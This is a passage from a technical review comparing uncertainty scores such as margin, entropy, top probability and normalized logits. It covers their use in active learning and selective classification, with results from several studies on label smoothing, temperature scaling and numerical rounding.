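The broadest comparison uses tabular data, in which each example is a row of numbers and categories. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues tested margin sampling against random choice and 13 other strategies in *Is Margin All You Need?* (2022), using a five-layer network on 69 datasets. The small experiments started with 30 labelled examples and added 10 each round, the medium ones started with 100 and added 50, and the large ones started with 300 and added 200. They repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data and counted a win only if the difference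 was significant at the 1 per cent level.

After three rounds of the medium version, margin sampling had 38 wins against random choice, 37 against BALD, and 36 against CoreSet, which picks inputs far from those already labelled. It had no losses against any of the three. The small and large versions showed the same pattern. Margin sampling was only slightly ahead of top probability and entropy.

In the medium version, margin sampling raised accuracy over random choice by about 1 to 3 per cent in relative terms, or roughly one to two percentage points for a network with 80 per cent accuracy. The two methods did not differ significantly on 31 of the 69 datasets. The results therefore support margin sampling more as a safe choice than as a way to greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

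BALD often did worse than random selection. Adding random noise to its scores improved its results, which Bahri and colleagues attribute to the selection becoming more like a random sample.

In 2026, Hofman and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, Letter (printed capitals described by 16 numbers) and RandomRBF (artificial data with five classes). For CIFAR-10, they started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all rounds, in per cent. For dropout and ensembles, entropy means the entropy of the averaged prediction.

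| Network | Selection | Letter | RandomRBF | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Random | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Single | Margin | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Single, label smoothing | Margin | 97.1 | 89.3 | 81.9 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | Entropy | 96.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | Mutual information | 96.2 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | Entropy | 95.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | Mutual information | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |

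Hofman and colleagues conclude that no method beats margin sampling on the tabular data, although dropout did slightly better on Letter in their results. On RandomRBF, both dropout and the ensemble did worse than a single network with inputs chosen at random. Only label smoothing, which changes the training but keeps margin sampling, clearly improved results on both datasets.

The RandomRBF results are also evidence against the argument for BALD. Removing the part of the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for the ensemble and 16.7 for dropout. Hofman and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful, so a score that ignores it loses useful information. They also acknowledge that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be poor.

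### Images

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble clearly beat a single network with margin sampling, by 84.3 to 81.5 per cent. Most of this gain came from better predictions. With randomly chosen data, the single network reached 79.4 per cent and the ensemble about 81.5, so averaging ten networks added about 2.1 points. Margin sampling also added 2.1 points to the single network. Together these two gains would give 83.6 per cent, which leaves only about 0.7 points for any advantage in how the ensemble selects data. Getting that advantage requires training ten networks in every round.

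Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) argue in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* that uncertainty sampling works less well when the network is poorly calibrated. Their method, CUSAL, estimates an input's calibration error by comparing its probabilities with the observed labels of examples that have similar outputs. It selects the inputs with the largest estimated error and uses the top probability to break ties. The table gives accuracy after the last round, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. BADGE selects inputs that are both uncertain and varied.

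| Selection | MNIST | House numbers | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 63.8 |
| Top probability | 95.5 | 89.5 | 79.6 | 66.1 |
| Margin | 95.1 | 89.4 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
| BALD | 95.5 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| CoreSet | 94.7 | 89.1 | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| BADGE | 95.7 | 89.6 | 80.3 | 67.0 |
| CUSAL | 95.9 | 90.1 | 81.9 | 67.0 |

BALD did much better here than on tabular data and beat margin sampling by 1.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. CUSAL had the highest accuracy on three datasets and tied with BADGE on CIFAR-10, but its largest lead over the next best method was 1.1 points. Top probability was within 0.9 points of CUSAL on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST.

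It is less clear that calibration explains the gains. To show that it matters, Bui and colleagues multiplied each input's logits by a random number and found that selection by top probability then gave lower accuracy than CUSAL. But using a different multiplier for each input also scrambles the ranking of inputs, which would harm selection whether or not calibration matters.

Bui and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labels to calibrate the network with temperature scaling, and accuracy fell significantly because the network had less training data. Hofman and colleagues also found that it lowered the accuracy of margin sampling on CIFAR-10, from 81.5 to 80.0 per cent. Temperature scaling hardly changes how inputs rank by uncertainty, so it does little to make up for the lost labels.

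### Text

An ensemble changes both the predictions and the choice of inputs, so its effect on selection is hard to isolate. Gonsior, Magino and colleagues (2022), in *To Softmax, or Not to Softmax*, avoided this problem by training two models at once. An ordinary model made the predictions, and a second model, with an alternative uncertainty method, only chose the texts to label.

Gonsior and colleagues tested eight alternatives to the plain softmax output, including Monte Carlo dropout, TrustScore, label smoothing, temperature scaling and two forms of ensemble disagreement. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, language models with just over 100 million parameters each, and the seven datasets included news, film reviews and questions. Each run started with 25 labelled texts and added 25 in each of 20 rounds. They repeated each experiment ten times with different starting texts and averaged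 the accuracy over the last five rounds.

No alternative beat top probability on both language models. Most came close, and evidential networks did well on both, but the two ensemble scores were far worse than everything else. The ensembles had only five members because training more would have taken too long, and a score based on five votes can take very few values. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence against larger ensembles or against averaging the members' probabilities.

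### Why margin often beats entropy with many classes

With many classes, probability spread thinly over unlikely ones can raise the entropy enough to outweigh a close contest between the top two.

Suppose a network identifies 100 plant species. It gives two species a probability of 0.5 each for one photograph, so the entropy is 0.69 and the margin is zero. For a second photograph, it gives one species 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining 99, so the entropy is 1.99 and the margin is almost 0.7. Entropy sampling labels the second photograph first, although that label has a 70% chance of confirming the prediction if the probabilities are right. Margin sampling starts with the first photograph, whose label will show which of the two species the plant is.

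The second photograph's label provides more information on average, but much of that information is about which unlikely species the plant might be. A network trained on few labels also has little basis for the small probabilities it assigns to those species.

Experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. Bahri and colleagues found that margin sampling did slightly better than entropy across 69 datasets, and Hofman and colleagues found that margin sampling was the best strategy on CIFAR-10. But neither group tested the reasoning directly by varying only the number of classes.

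### Very small starting sets

A network trained on a few labels may put the boundary in the wrong place, and margin sampling then selects points to label near that misplaced boundary. Jiang and Gupta (2019) show this in *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* with two overlapping clouds of points and 40 labeled points to start. The first 50 points that margin sampling selected from a pool of 8,000 lay in a narrow band along the initial, badly placed boundary.

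Starting with few labels often hurts uncertainty sampling less than one would expect. In the small version of Bahri and colleagues' experiment, which started with only 30 labels, margin sampling had 26 wins over random choice and no losses after seven rounds. They had expected random choice to do best on many datasets. With small batches and frequent retraining, the decision boundary can move before many labels are wasted. Gonsior and colleagues, however, found that accuracy in the first few rounds depended heavily on which 25 texts a run started with, so they measured only the last five rounds.

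The usual remedy is a larger random starting set. Another is to cluster the pool and label a typical example from each large cluster that has no labeled examples yet. One such method, TypiClust, did no better than random selection in the small tabular experiment.

### Large batches and near-copies

Ranking a whole batch at once ignores what the network would learn about the other inputs from the first label. In the example below, each batch for a digit classifier is limited to three images, and the pool includes three photographs of the same crossed seven.

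| Input | Margin | Three smallest margins | Smallest margins, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed seven, photograph 1 | 0.02 | labelled | labelled |
| Crossed seven, photograph 2 | 0.03 | labelled | |
| Crossed seven, photograph 3 | 0.04 | labelled | |
| Slanted 4 | 0.06 | | labelled |
| 2 with a loop | 0.09 | | labelled |
| Plain 1 | 0.95 | | |

Margin sampling uses all three labels on photographs of the crossed 7. If the team labelled one input at a time, training on the first photograph would probably raise the margins of the other two, and the slanted 4 would come next. Clustering gives much the same result without retraining between labels. BALD does not solve the problem of redundant labels, because it also scores each input separately.

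Jiang and Gupta measured the effect of batch size by starting with 100 labels and adding a single batch. Margin sampling did well with small batches on all their public benchmark datasets, but did poorly with large batches on two of the datasets, shuttle and magic04. Its performance relative to random choice declined as the batch grew from 1,000 to 50,000 on two private datasets from an internet company.

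Jiang and Gupta's remedy, min-margin, trains 25 models on random resamples of the labelled data and gives each input the smallest of its 25 margins, so the batch spreads over 25 boundaries instead of one. Min-margin was as good as margin sampling with small batches and better with large ones. Jiang and Gupta also prove that it selects points closer to the true boundary in a simple two-dimensional case. With 100 starting labels per class, however, the proof requires a batch of at least 138,000 inputs and a pool of about 166 million, so the support for min-margin at ordinary sizes comes from the experiments.

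Jiang also worked on the later comparison on 69 datasets, where min-margin performed slightly worse than plain margin sampling. Each batch in that comparison had at most 200 inputs, and the network was retrained after each batch.

Cluster-Margin, designed for batches of 100,000 or more, selects inputs as in the last column of the example. It shortlists the inputs with the smallest margins, then goes through their clusters from smallest to largest, taking one random input from each and repeating until the batch is full. On the tabular data, Bahri and colleagues found it significantly worse than margin sampling when clusters averaged ten inputs, and about equal when they averaged 1.25. Forcing variety on a small batch can therefore hurt performance more than including a few near-copies would.

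Some methods that use clusters can still keep duplicates. In *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples*, Arya, Basha and colleagues (2026) shortlist the inputs with the lowest top probability and keep those farthest from their cluster centres. If all three photographs of the crossed seven are far from the centre, this rule keeps all three. Taking one input per cluster would avoid that if the clusters were small enough to separate different kinds of digit.

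### Noisy labels and outliers

Wrong and arbitrary labels are most common near the boundary between classes, where uncertainty sampling selects its inputs. Suppose two classes follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier is wrong on 16 per cent of all inputs but on 50 per cent of those at the boundary, so the labels that uncertainty sampling collects there are close to random.

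Outliers cause a similar problem. A garbled review may get a very uncertain prediction, but its label gives the model little information about ordinary reviews. Gonsior and colleagues report that labelling only the most uncertain texts could do worse than choosing texts at random, which they attribute to outliers. When they skipped the most uncertain 5 per cent of the pool and labelled the next most uncertain texts, most methods improved, including top probability. The gains were largest on AG News and TREC-6, a set of questions in six categories.

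Skipping these texts made entropy sampling worse, which is hard to explain. Five of the seven datasets have only two classes, so entropy and top probability should select the same texts from those datasets, with or without skipping. The difference between the two methods must come from the other two datasets, randomness in training or a detail of the implementation.

The remedy's threshold is also hard to choose in a new project, because the team does not have the labels to compare values. Gonsior and colleagues chose 5 per cent by trying several values, though they say values up to 10 per cent also worked well. The team can instead look through the most uncertain inputs before labelling and discard obvious rubbish, which requires no threshold.

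### Rare classes

A small random starting set may contain no examples of a rare class. If a class makes up 1 per cent of the pool, a random set of 30 misses it 74 per cent of the time, and a set of 300 misses it 5 per cent. When the class is missing, nothing in training teaches the network to give it any probability. The network may then confidently assign members of that class to other classes, and uncertainty sampling would leave them in the pool.

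The experiments show no such harm from mild imbalance. Bui and colleagues included the house-number dataset because some digits are more common than others. Margin sampling beat random choice by 1.8 points on that dataset and by 1.6 to 2.2 points on the other three. The house-number dataset does not test severe imbalance, because every digit is common enough to appear in a moderately sized starting set. A team that knows a rare class exists can include some examples of it in the starting set.

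### More features than labels

Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023) prove in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* that margin sampling can do worse than random sampling, even when every label is correct and the true boundary is known. Their proof covers logistic regression, a linear classifier, with two classes and far fewer labels than features.

In their model, one feature determines the class and all the others are random noise. An input near the true boundary has a value close to zero on the feature that matters, but its noise features are as large as any other input's. A classifier trained on such inputs can separate them more easily by noise than by signal. Inputs far from the boundary have a stronger signal and the same amount of noise, so training on them produces a better classifier.

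A rough calculation with 1,000 standard normal features and 100 labels shows the size of the effect. With so few labels, a linear classifier behaves much like one that averages the labelled inputs after flipping the sign of those in the negative class. The noise in that average has a length of about √(999/100), or 3.16. For random inputs, the signal is their average distance from the boundary, 0.80, which gives an error rate of about 42 per cent. If the selected inputs are ten times closer to the boundary, the signal falls to 0.08 and the error rate rises to 49 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

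Margin sampling does even worse when the true boundary is known, because it can then find the inputs with the weakest signal. This failure therefore has a different cause from the failure with a small starting set, which comes from a badly placed first boundary.

Țifrea and colleagues tested the prediction on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features each. They balanced the classes and removed the examples that a linear classifier trained on all the data got wrong, so that neither imbalance nor label noise could explain the result. Starting with six labels, they compared random choice with margin sampling at budgets of up to a quarter of the number of features. On most datasets, random choice was more likely to give the lower test error over a wide range of budgets, though margin sampling usually overtook it as the budget grew.

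They also measured the largest gains and losses from margin sampling at the budgets where random choice tended to win. On nine of the 15 datasets, the largest losses were typically bigger than the largest gains. Removing the quarter of the pool closest to the true boundary improved margin sampling considerably, as the theory predicts.

That remedy can't be used in practice, because finding those inputs requires knowing the true boundary. Skipping inputs near the current estimated boundary did not help. Even with some random choices mixed in, margin sampling still did worse than random sampling at many budgets. CoreSet beat margin sampling but often lost to random sampling. A larger random starting set reduced the gap, but this amounts to using margin sampling for a smaller share of the labels.

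The proof may not apply to neural networks, which learn their own features. Țifrea and colleagues report that margin sampling also did poorly with deep networks on several image tasks. However, margin sampling beat random choice by about two points in both CIFAR-10 experiments described above. The number of labels may explain some of the difference, since Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000.

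## Surveys of released classifiers and the effect of training choices

Most of the researchers behind these experiments trained their own networks, but an engineering team is more likely to download a classifier that someone else trained, usually to be as accurate as possible. Surveys of such classifiers found that the top probability ranks errors well for some and badly for others, including some of the most accurate. Much of this difference seems to come from training, and a small change to the score often removes it.

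### A survey of 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 ImageNet classifiers from the public libraries Torchvision and timm. They ranked each model's predictions by highest softmax probability.

The models differed much more in selective prediction than one would expect from their overall accuracies. One vision transformer reached 99 per cent accuracy on the images it accepted at 47 per cent coverage, and 95 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with about 86 per cent accuracy on all images, did not reach 95 per cent at any coverage. Its error rate rose again at low coverage because its most confident predictions were wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

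Another transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, has lower accuracy and a worse AURC than EfficientNet-V2-XL, but it exceeds 95 per cent accuracy at every coverage below 50 per cent. A team that needs 95 per cent accuracy and can have people classify half of its images would do better with ViT-B/32-SAM.

The network design does not explain these results, because vision transformers trained with other recipes did much worse. The amount of training data does not explain them either. Plex L, a large transformer pretrained on four billion images, had an AUROC of 87.7 per cent. Eighteen transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a far smaller collection, had higher AUROCs, up to 88.5 per cent. Two of the eighteen had only 22 and 36 million parameters. Galil and colleagues looked for a common factor in the successful recipes and found none.

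They had more success comparing pairs of models that differed in a single training method. Knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" network, improved AUROC more than any other training method they examined. It often helped even when the teacher's AUROC was much lower than the student's.

Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes consistently lowered AUROC, but Galil and colleagues scored the dropout predictions by entropy and the single-pass predictions by top probability, so the comparison changed both the prediction method and the score. On some ImageNet models, switching from top probability to entropy lowers AUROC a lot even without dropout.

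### Temperature scaling and logit normalization

A bad ranking can come from the network or from the formula that turns its output into a score. Cattelan and Silva separated the two by keeping each model's predictions fixed and changing only the score. They used two transformations of the logits, each of which needs only one forward pass.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

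pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the softmax probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes the predicted class. Engineers usually choose the T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out examples, which improves calibration. Cattelan and Silva also tried choosing the T that minimizes AURC.

Temperature can change the ranking of inputs only when there are more than two classes, because with two classes the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. The table shows two outputs of a ten-class network.

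| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 0.25 | Gap between top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then nine 0s | 0.69 | 0.99994 | 3 |
| 2, then 0, then eight −10s | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 2 |

At T = 1, the first output is less certain because nine other classes share 0.31 of the probability. At T = 0.25, those nine classes hardly count, and the first output becomes the more certain one. The reason is clear when the top probability is written in terms of gaps between logits, with z₁ the largest:

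p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ₌₂ exp(−(z₁ − zⱼ)/T))

As the temperature T falls, the terms for the lower-ranked classes shrink much faster than the term for the runner-up, so at very low temperatures the ranking is almost the same as ranking by the gap between the top two logits.

If the probabilities at T = 1 are correct, Chow's rule applies and lowering the temperature can only make the order of inputs worse. Lowering it helps if the network gives unlikely classes too much probability.

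Logit normalization subtracts the mean logit μ and divides by the overall size of the logits:

vᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The score is the largest vᵢ, with no softmax. A larger exponent p gives more weight to the large logits relative to the small ones. With p = 5, the outputs in the table score 0.99997 and 0.945, so normalization also ranks the first as more certain. A team that can see only the softmax probabilities can use their logarithms in place of the logits, because the two differ by a constant that disappears when the mean is subtracted.

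Neither method helps in a two-class task. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the inputs, and normalization gives every input the same score. Subtracting the mean turns the two logits into a number and its negative, so dividing the larger one by their p-norm gives 2^(−1/p) regardless of the gap between them.

### Which classifiers improve

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, including some that Galil and colleagues had singled out. They tuned T and p on 5,000 images, measured the results on another 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

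To compare models with different error rates, they rescaled AURC:

normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect ranking)

Normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 on average for a random one. The ten inputs used earlier to illustrate AURC have an AURC of 0.0436 and an error rate of 0.20. A perfect ranking of them would have an AURC of 0.0311, so their normalized AURC is 0.07.

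The table compares VGG16, an older network with an accuracy of 71.6 per cent, and EfficientNet-V2-XL, the model that never reached 95 per cent in the earlier survey. Lower values are better.

| Score | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Margin | 0.190 | 0.382 |
| Gini score | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Entropy | 0.197 | 0.597 |
| Largest logit | 0.338 | 0.768 |
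| Gap between top two logits | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Top probability, T chosen for calibration | 0.185 | 0.351 |
| Top probability, T chosen for AURC | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Largest normalized logit | 0.202 | 0.169 |

For VGG16, no score improves meaningfully on the top probability, and normalization makes the ranking worse. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalization cuts the score by 62 per cent and raises AUROC from 77 to 87 per cent. With normalized logits, this model reaches an error rate of 2 per cent while accepting 55.3 per cent of the images, whereas with the top probability it could not reach that error rate at any coverage.

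The other softmax scores do not solve this problem, and entropy is the worst of them. This is probably because, as in active learning, a little probability spread over many unlikely classes raises the entropy of even a confident prediction. Cattelan and Silva measured this spread in a related network, EfficientNet-B3. The classes ranked 100th or lower together added twice as much to the softmax denominator as the second-ranked class. After temperature scaling for AURC, they added only 0.5 per cent as much.

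The gap between the top two logits works well on EfficientNet-V2-XL without tuning, which supports the earlier proposal to use logit margins for selective classification. But it does worse than the top softmax probability on VGG16, so it is not a safe replacement for every model.

For 58 of the 84 models, at least one method lowered normalized AURC by more than 0.01 compared with the top probability. The four released versions of MnasNet, a small network for mobile phones, differ in width (the number of units per layer), and they suggest that design does not determine which models can be improved.

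| MnasNet width | Accuracy (%) | Top probability | With normalization where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.8 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| 0.75 | 71.2 | 0.306 | 0.197 |
| 1.0 | 73.5 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 1.3 | 76.5 | 0.327 | 0.183 |

The top probability's normalized AURC varies with no relation to width, so differences in training are a more likely cause. After normalization, the four versions have similar results. Across the whole survey, normalization likewise left AURC almost entirely dependent on accuracy. The trade-off in the earlier survey, in which some accurate models' errors seemed undetectable, therefore largely disappears when each model is given a suitable score.

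### Labels needed and corrupted images

On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images, less than one for every two classes, were enough to choose the p used in normalization nearly as well as possible. Using p = 5 for every model gave almost the same average gain as tuning it. A team still needs some labels to decide whether to normalize, since normalization would harm a model like VGG16. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the top probability whenever normalization shows no gain on the labelled images.

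A few hundred labelled images can reveal a fall in normalized AURC from 0.440 to 0.169, but choosing among top probability, entropy and margin takes far more labels because the three scores perform almost equally well. In Kuboyama's experiment on six further CIFAR classifiers, identifying the best score with certainty again required 70 to 87 per cent of the 10,000 labels. Those classifiers were small networks and the experiment did not include normalization, so it gives little evidence on whether recent ImageNet models need it. Both large surveys predate many of the classifiers available in 2026.

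The repair also helped on changed images. Cattelan and Silva tuned p on ordinary photographs and then tested the models on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8 per cent on ordinary images to 58.9 per cent at the second corruption strength. Rejecting the least confident predictions could restore the original accuracy. The model could then keep 52.3 per cent of the images if confidence was measured by the top probability, and 58.6 per cent if it was measured with normalized logits. On ImageNetV2, the shares were 76.2 and 78.7 per cent.

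Ranking worsened on the changed images for every model, but roughly in line with the drop in accuracy. A team can therefore expect to reject many more inputs when conditions change, even with a well-chosen score.

### Label smoothing

Xia and colleagues identified one likely cause of the poor rankings. Label smoothing is a common training technique that replaces the usual target, a probability of 1 for the correct class, with something softer. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the loss for one example is

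loss = −Σₖ [(1 − α)yₖ + α/K] log pₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the rest. The technique often improves accuracy because it discourages the network from memorizing its training labels.

Label smoothing should not affect the ranking if the network fits the data perfectly. With smoothing of 0.1 over 1,000 classes, a true probability of 0.9 would become 0.8101 and one of 0.5 would become 0.4501, so the order would stay the same. The harm to the ranking must therefore come from inputs that the network fits badly.

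Xia and colleagues explain it through the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the logits. Let ηₖ be the true probability of class k. The average gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − ηₖ. With smoothing it is pₖ − (1 − α)ηₖ − α/K. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing:

α(ηₖ − 1/K)

A training step moves a logit opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the logit. For the predicted class, ηₖ is the probability that the prediction is right. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit most on inputs where the network is probably right.

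Suppose a network gives two images the same softmax output, but its prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right on one and 0.3 on the other. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra downward push is 0.0899 for the first and 0.0299 for the second. The network ends up less confident in the prediction that is more likely to be right, which is the opposite of what selective classification requires.

This argument is about individual training steps, so it needs to be checked on fully trained networks. Xia and colleagues compared correct and incorrect predictions with the same top probability. The incorrect predictions had higher top logits in networks trained with label smoothing, but there was little difference in networks trained without it.

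### Controlled experiments on smoothing

To measure the effect on selection, Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, changing only the smoothing strength α between runs. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the network answered every input. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing did more harm. To keep the error rate within 1 per cent, every smoothed network would have had to reject nearly all images.

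They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. The table shows the errors among the 9,088 images that each network was most confident about, a tenth of the total.

| Smoothing α | ResNet-50, errors on photographs | ResNet-50, errors on sketches | ResNet-50, error rate (%) | Vision transformer, error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
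| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Even light smoothing nearly tripled the ResNet-50's errors, and most of the additional errors were on sketches. This is consistent with the explanation that smoothing does the most harm where the network fits the data badly.

The same problem appeared when networks classified every pixel of a street scene. Both an ordinary and a smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident in the mistake. A driving system that slows down when uncertain would be less likely to slow down there if it used the smoothed network.

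Smoothing also worsened AURC on film reviews and, to a lesser extent, on two tabular datasets. These tasks had only two classes, so a spread of probability over many unlikely classes cannot fully explain the harm. The obvious remedy is to retrain without smoothing, because temperature scaling and logit normalization cannot repair the ranking in two-class tasks.

On ImageNet, normalization brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones. It works because it uses the size of the top logit, which the softmax mostly discards. Suppose two images have top logits of 12 and 14, runner-up logits of 9 and 11, and zeros for the other 998 classes. Their top probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.947 and 0.952. With p = 5, their normalized scores are 0.958 and 0.949, so the image with the larger logits now ranks as less certain. A smoothed network is more likely to misclassify that image. In an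 ordinary network, the size of the top logit adds little information, so normalization has little effect.

Many of the models that did badly in the two surveys used label smoothing, including EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, Swin Transformer and several Torchvision models. Smoothing is probably a major cause of their poor rankings, but it may not be the only one because the released models differ in many other ways. Galil and colleagues reported that some of the best-ranking transformers also used smoothing, which would count against this explanation, but Xia and colleagues later found no sign of it in those models' original papers or code. Some papers do not mention smoothing, so a team may have to check the training code.

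Smoothing can still be worthwhile in active learning, where the aim is an accurate final model rather than a reliable ranking of its errors. The tabular experiments by Hofman and colleagues are an example.

### Mixup and distillation

Mixup also trains on soft labels. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets targets of 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix, a variant, pastes a patch of one image into another and weights the two labels by the area each image covers. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that both mixup and label smoothing can make a network's errors harder to detect from its confidence.

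There is less evidence on mixup than on smoothing. Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their training because it changes the labels and would have obscured the effect of α. They suggest that a similar gradient analysis might apply to mixup, but have not carried one out. Many ImageNet recipes combine mixup with smoothing, so comparisons between released models cannot separate their effects.

Distillation also uses soft labels and had the best results in the larger survey, so soft labels are not harmful in themselves. Galil and colleagues leave the cause open, but distillation may do better than label smoothing because a teacher's probabilities vary from image to image. A teacher may give a blurred wolf 0.6 for "wolf" and 0.35 for "husky", but a clear one 0.98 for "wolf". Label smoothing gives both images the same target, so the target doesn't show which is harder. This would also explain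 why a student can benefit from a teacher that ranks its own errors poorly, as long as the teacher's probabilities still contain some useful information.

### Better calibration without a better ranking

Cattelan and Silva found that models with many top probabilities close to 1 tended to rank their errors well, while the models that normalization improved tended to be underconfident. This is the opposite of what one might expect, given modern networks' reputation for overconfidence.

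Temperature scaling usually improved AUROC in the larger survey, mainly for models whose best temperature for calibration was below 1. AUROC more often got worse for models with a temperature above 1. The small gains on CIFAR-100 reported earlier are consistent with this, because the effect on the ranking depends on the network and on how far the temperature is from 1.

The temperature that gives the best calibration may not give the best ranking. The table shows averages over Cattelan and Silva's 84 models. The gain is the fall in normalized AURC compared with the plain top probability. Losses and gains below 0.01 count as zero.

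| Score | Calibration error | Average gain in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.131 | 0 |
| Top probability, T chosen for calibration | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Top probability, T chosen for AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| Top probability after normalization | 0.108 | 0.068 |

Choosing the temperature T for calibration removed most of the calibration error but gave the smallest improvement in ranking. The largest improvement came from normalization followed by a softmax, but the resulting probabilities were almost as badly calibrated as the original ones. A low temperature can improve the ranking by removing the influence of unlikely classes, but it can also push all the probabilities too close to 1. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, normalization turned underconfident predictions into overconfident ones.

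The correlation between ranking and calibration changes sign between network families. Among 33 ResNets, models with a better AUROC also tended to have a lower calibration error, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Among 28 XCiT transformers trained without distillation, the correlation was +0.76, so models with a better AUROC tended to be worse calibrated. A team that needs both good ranking and good calibration can use normalized logits to decide which inputs to reject and calibrated probabilities to show to users.

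### Probabilities that round to 1

Rounding alone can make a very confident network lose part of its ranking. Machine learning programs usually store numbers in 32 bits, and sometimes in 16 to save space, so they round a top probability that is close enough to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when the gap between the logits exceeds about 8 at 16 bits, 17 at 32 bits and 37 at 64 bits. Inputs with gaps of 20 and 30 therefore tie at 32 bits, although the second prediction is far more confident.

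Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits at 16 bits to save disk space and the softmax baseline did much worse. They then repeated their measurements at three levels of precision. The table gives results for the top probability on ordinary test images.

| Network and dataset | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
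| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 72.7 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82 per cent of the outputs at 32 bits. An error among them has the same score as thousands of correct predictions, so it cannot be ranked near the uncertain end. The convolutional network was less confident and lost almost nothing at 32 bits. The transformer's loss at 32 bits, the standard precision, is larger than many of the differences between uncertainty methods in published comparisons, so a new method can appear to beat the top probability only because rounding has made the baseline worse.

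Converting the logits to 64 bits before applying the softmax fixes the problem. Converting the probabilities afterwards does not help, because rounding has already erased the differences. Jaeger and colleagues also suggest first dividing the logits by a temperature above 1, which makes rounding rarer but can change the order of the inputs when there are more than two classes. Lowering the temperature, as many underconfident models require, makes rounding more common. At T = 0.25, every gap between logits becomes four times as large, so 64-bit precision matters more.

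Ranking inputs by the log-odds of the top probability, z₁ − log Σⱼ₌₂ exp(zⱼ), also avoids the problem without changing the order. The log-odds rise and fall with the top probability, but they can be calculated directly from the logits and do not bunch up near 1.

Coarse calculations can also produce different results for scores that rank inputs identically. One version of DOCTOR ranks inputs the same way as the top probability, yet the paper that introduced DOCTOR reported different results for the two. Cattelan and Silva suspect that numerical imprecision and testing only a limited number of thresholds together caused the difference.

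## Stress tests: unfamiliar inputs, attacks and confident errors

Most of the tests so far used inputs from classes that the network had learned. A deployed classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of those classes, and sometimes inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. The standard objection to softmax scores is that a softmax layer has no built-in way to lower its confidence on such inputs.

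### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a formal version of this objection in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own linear formula for the logits.

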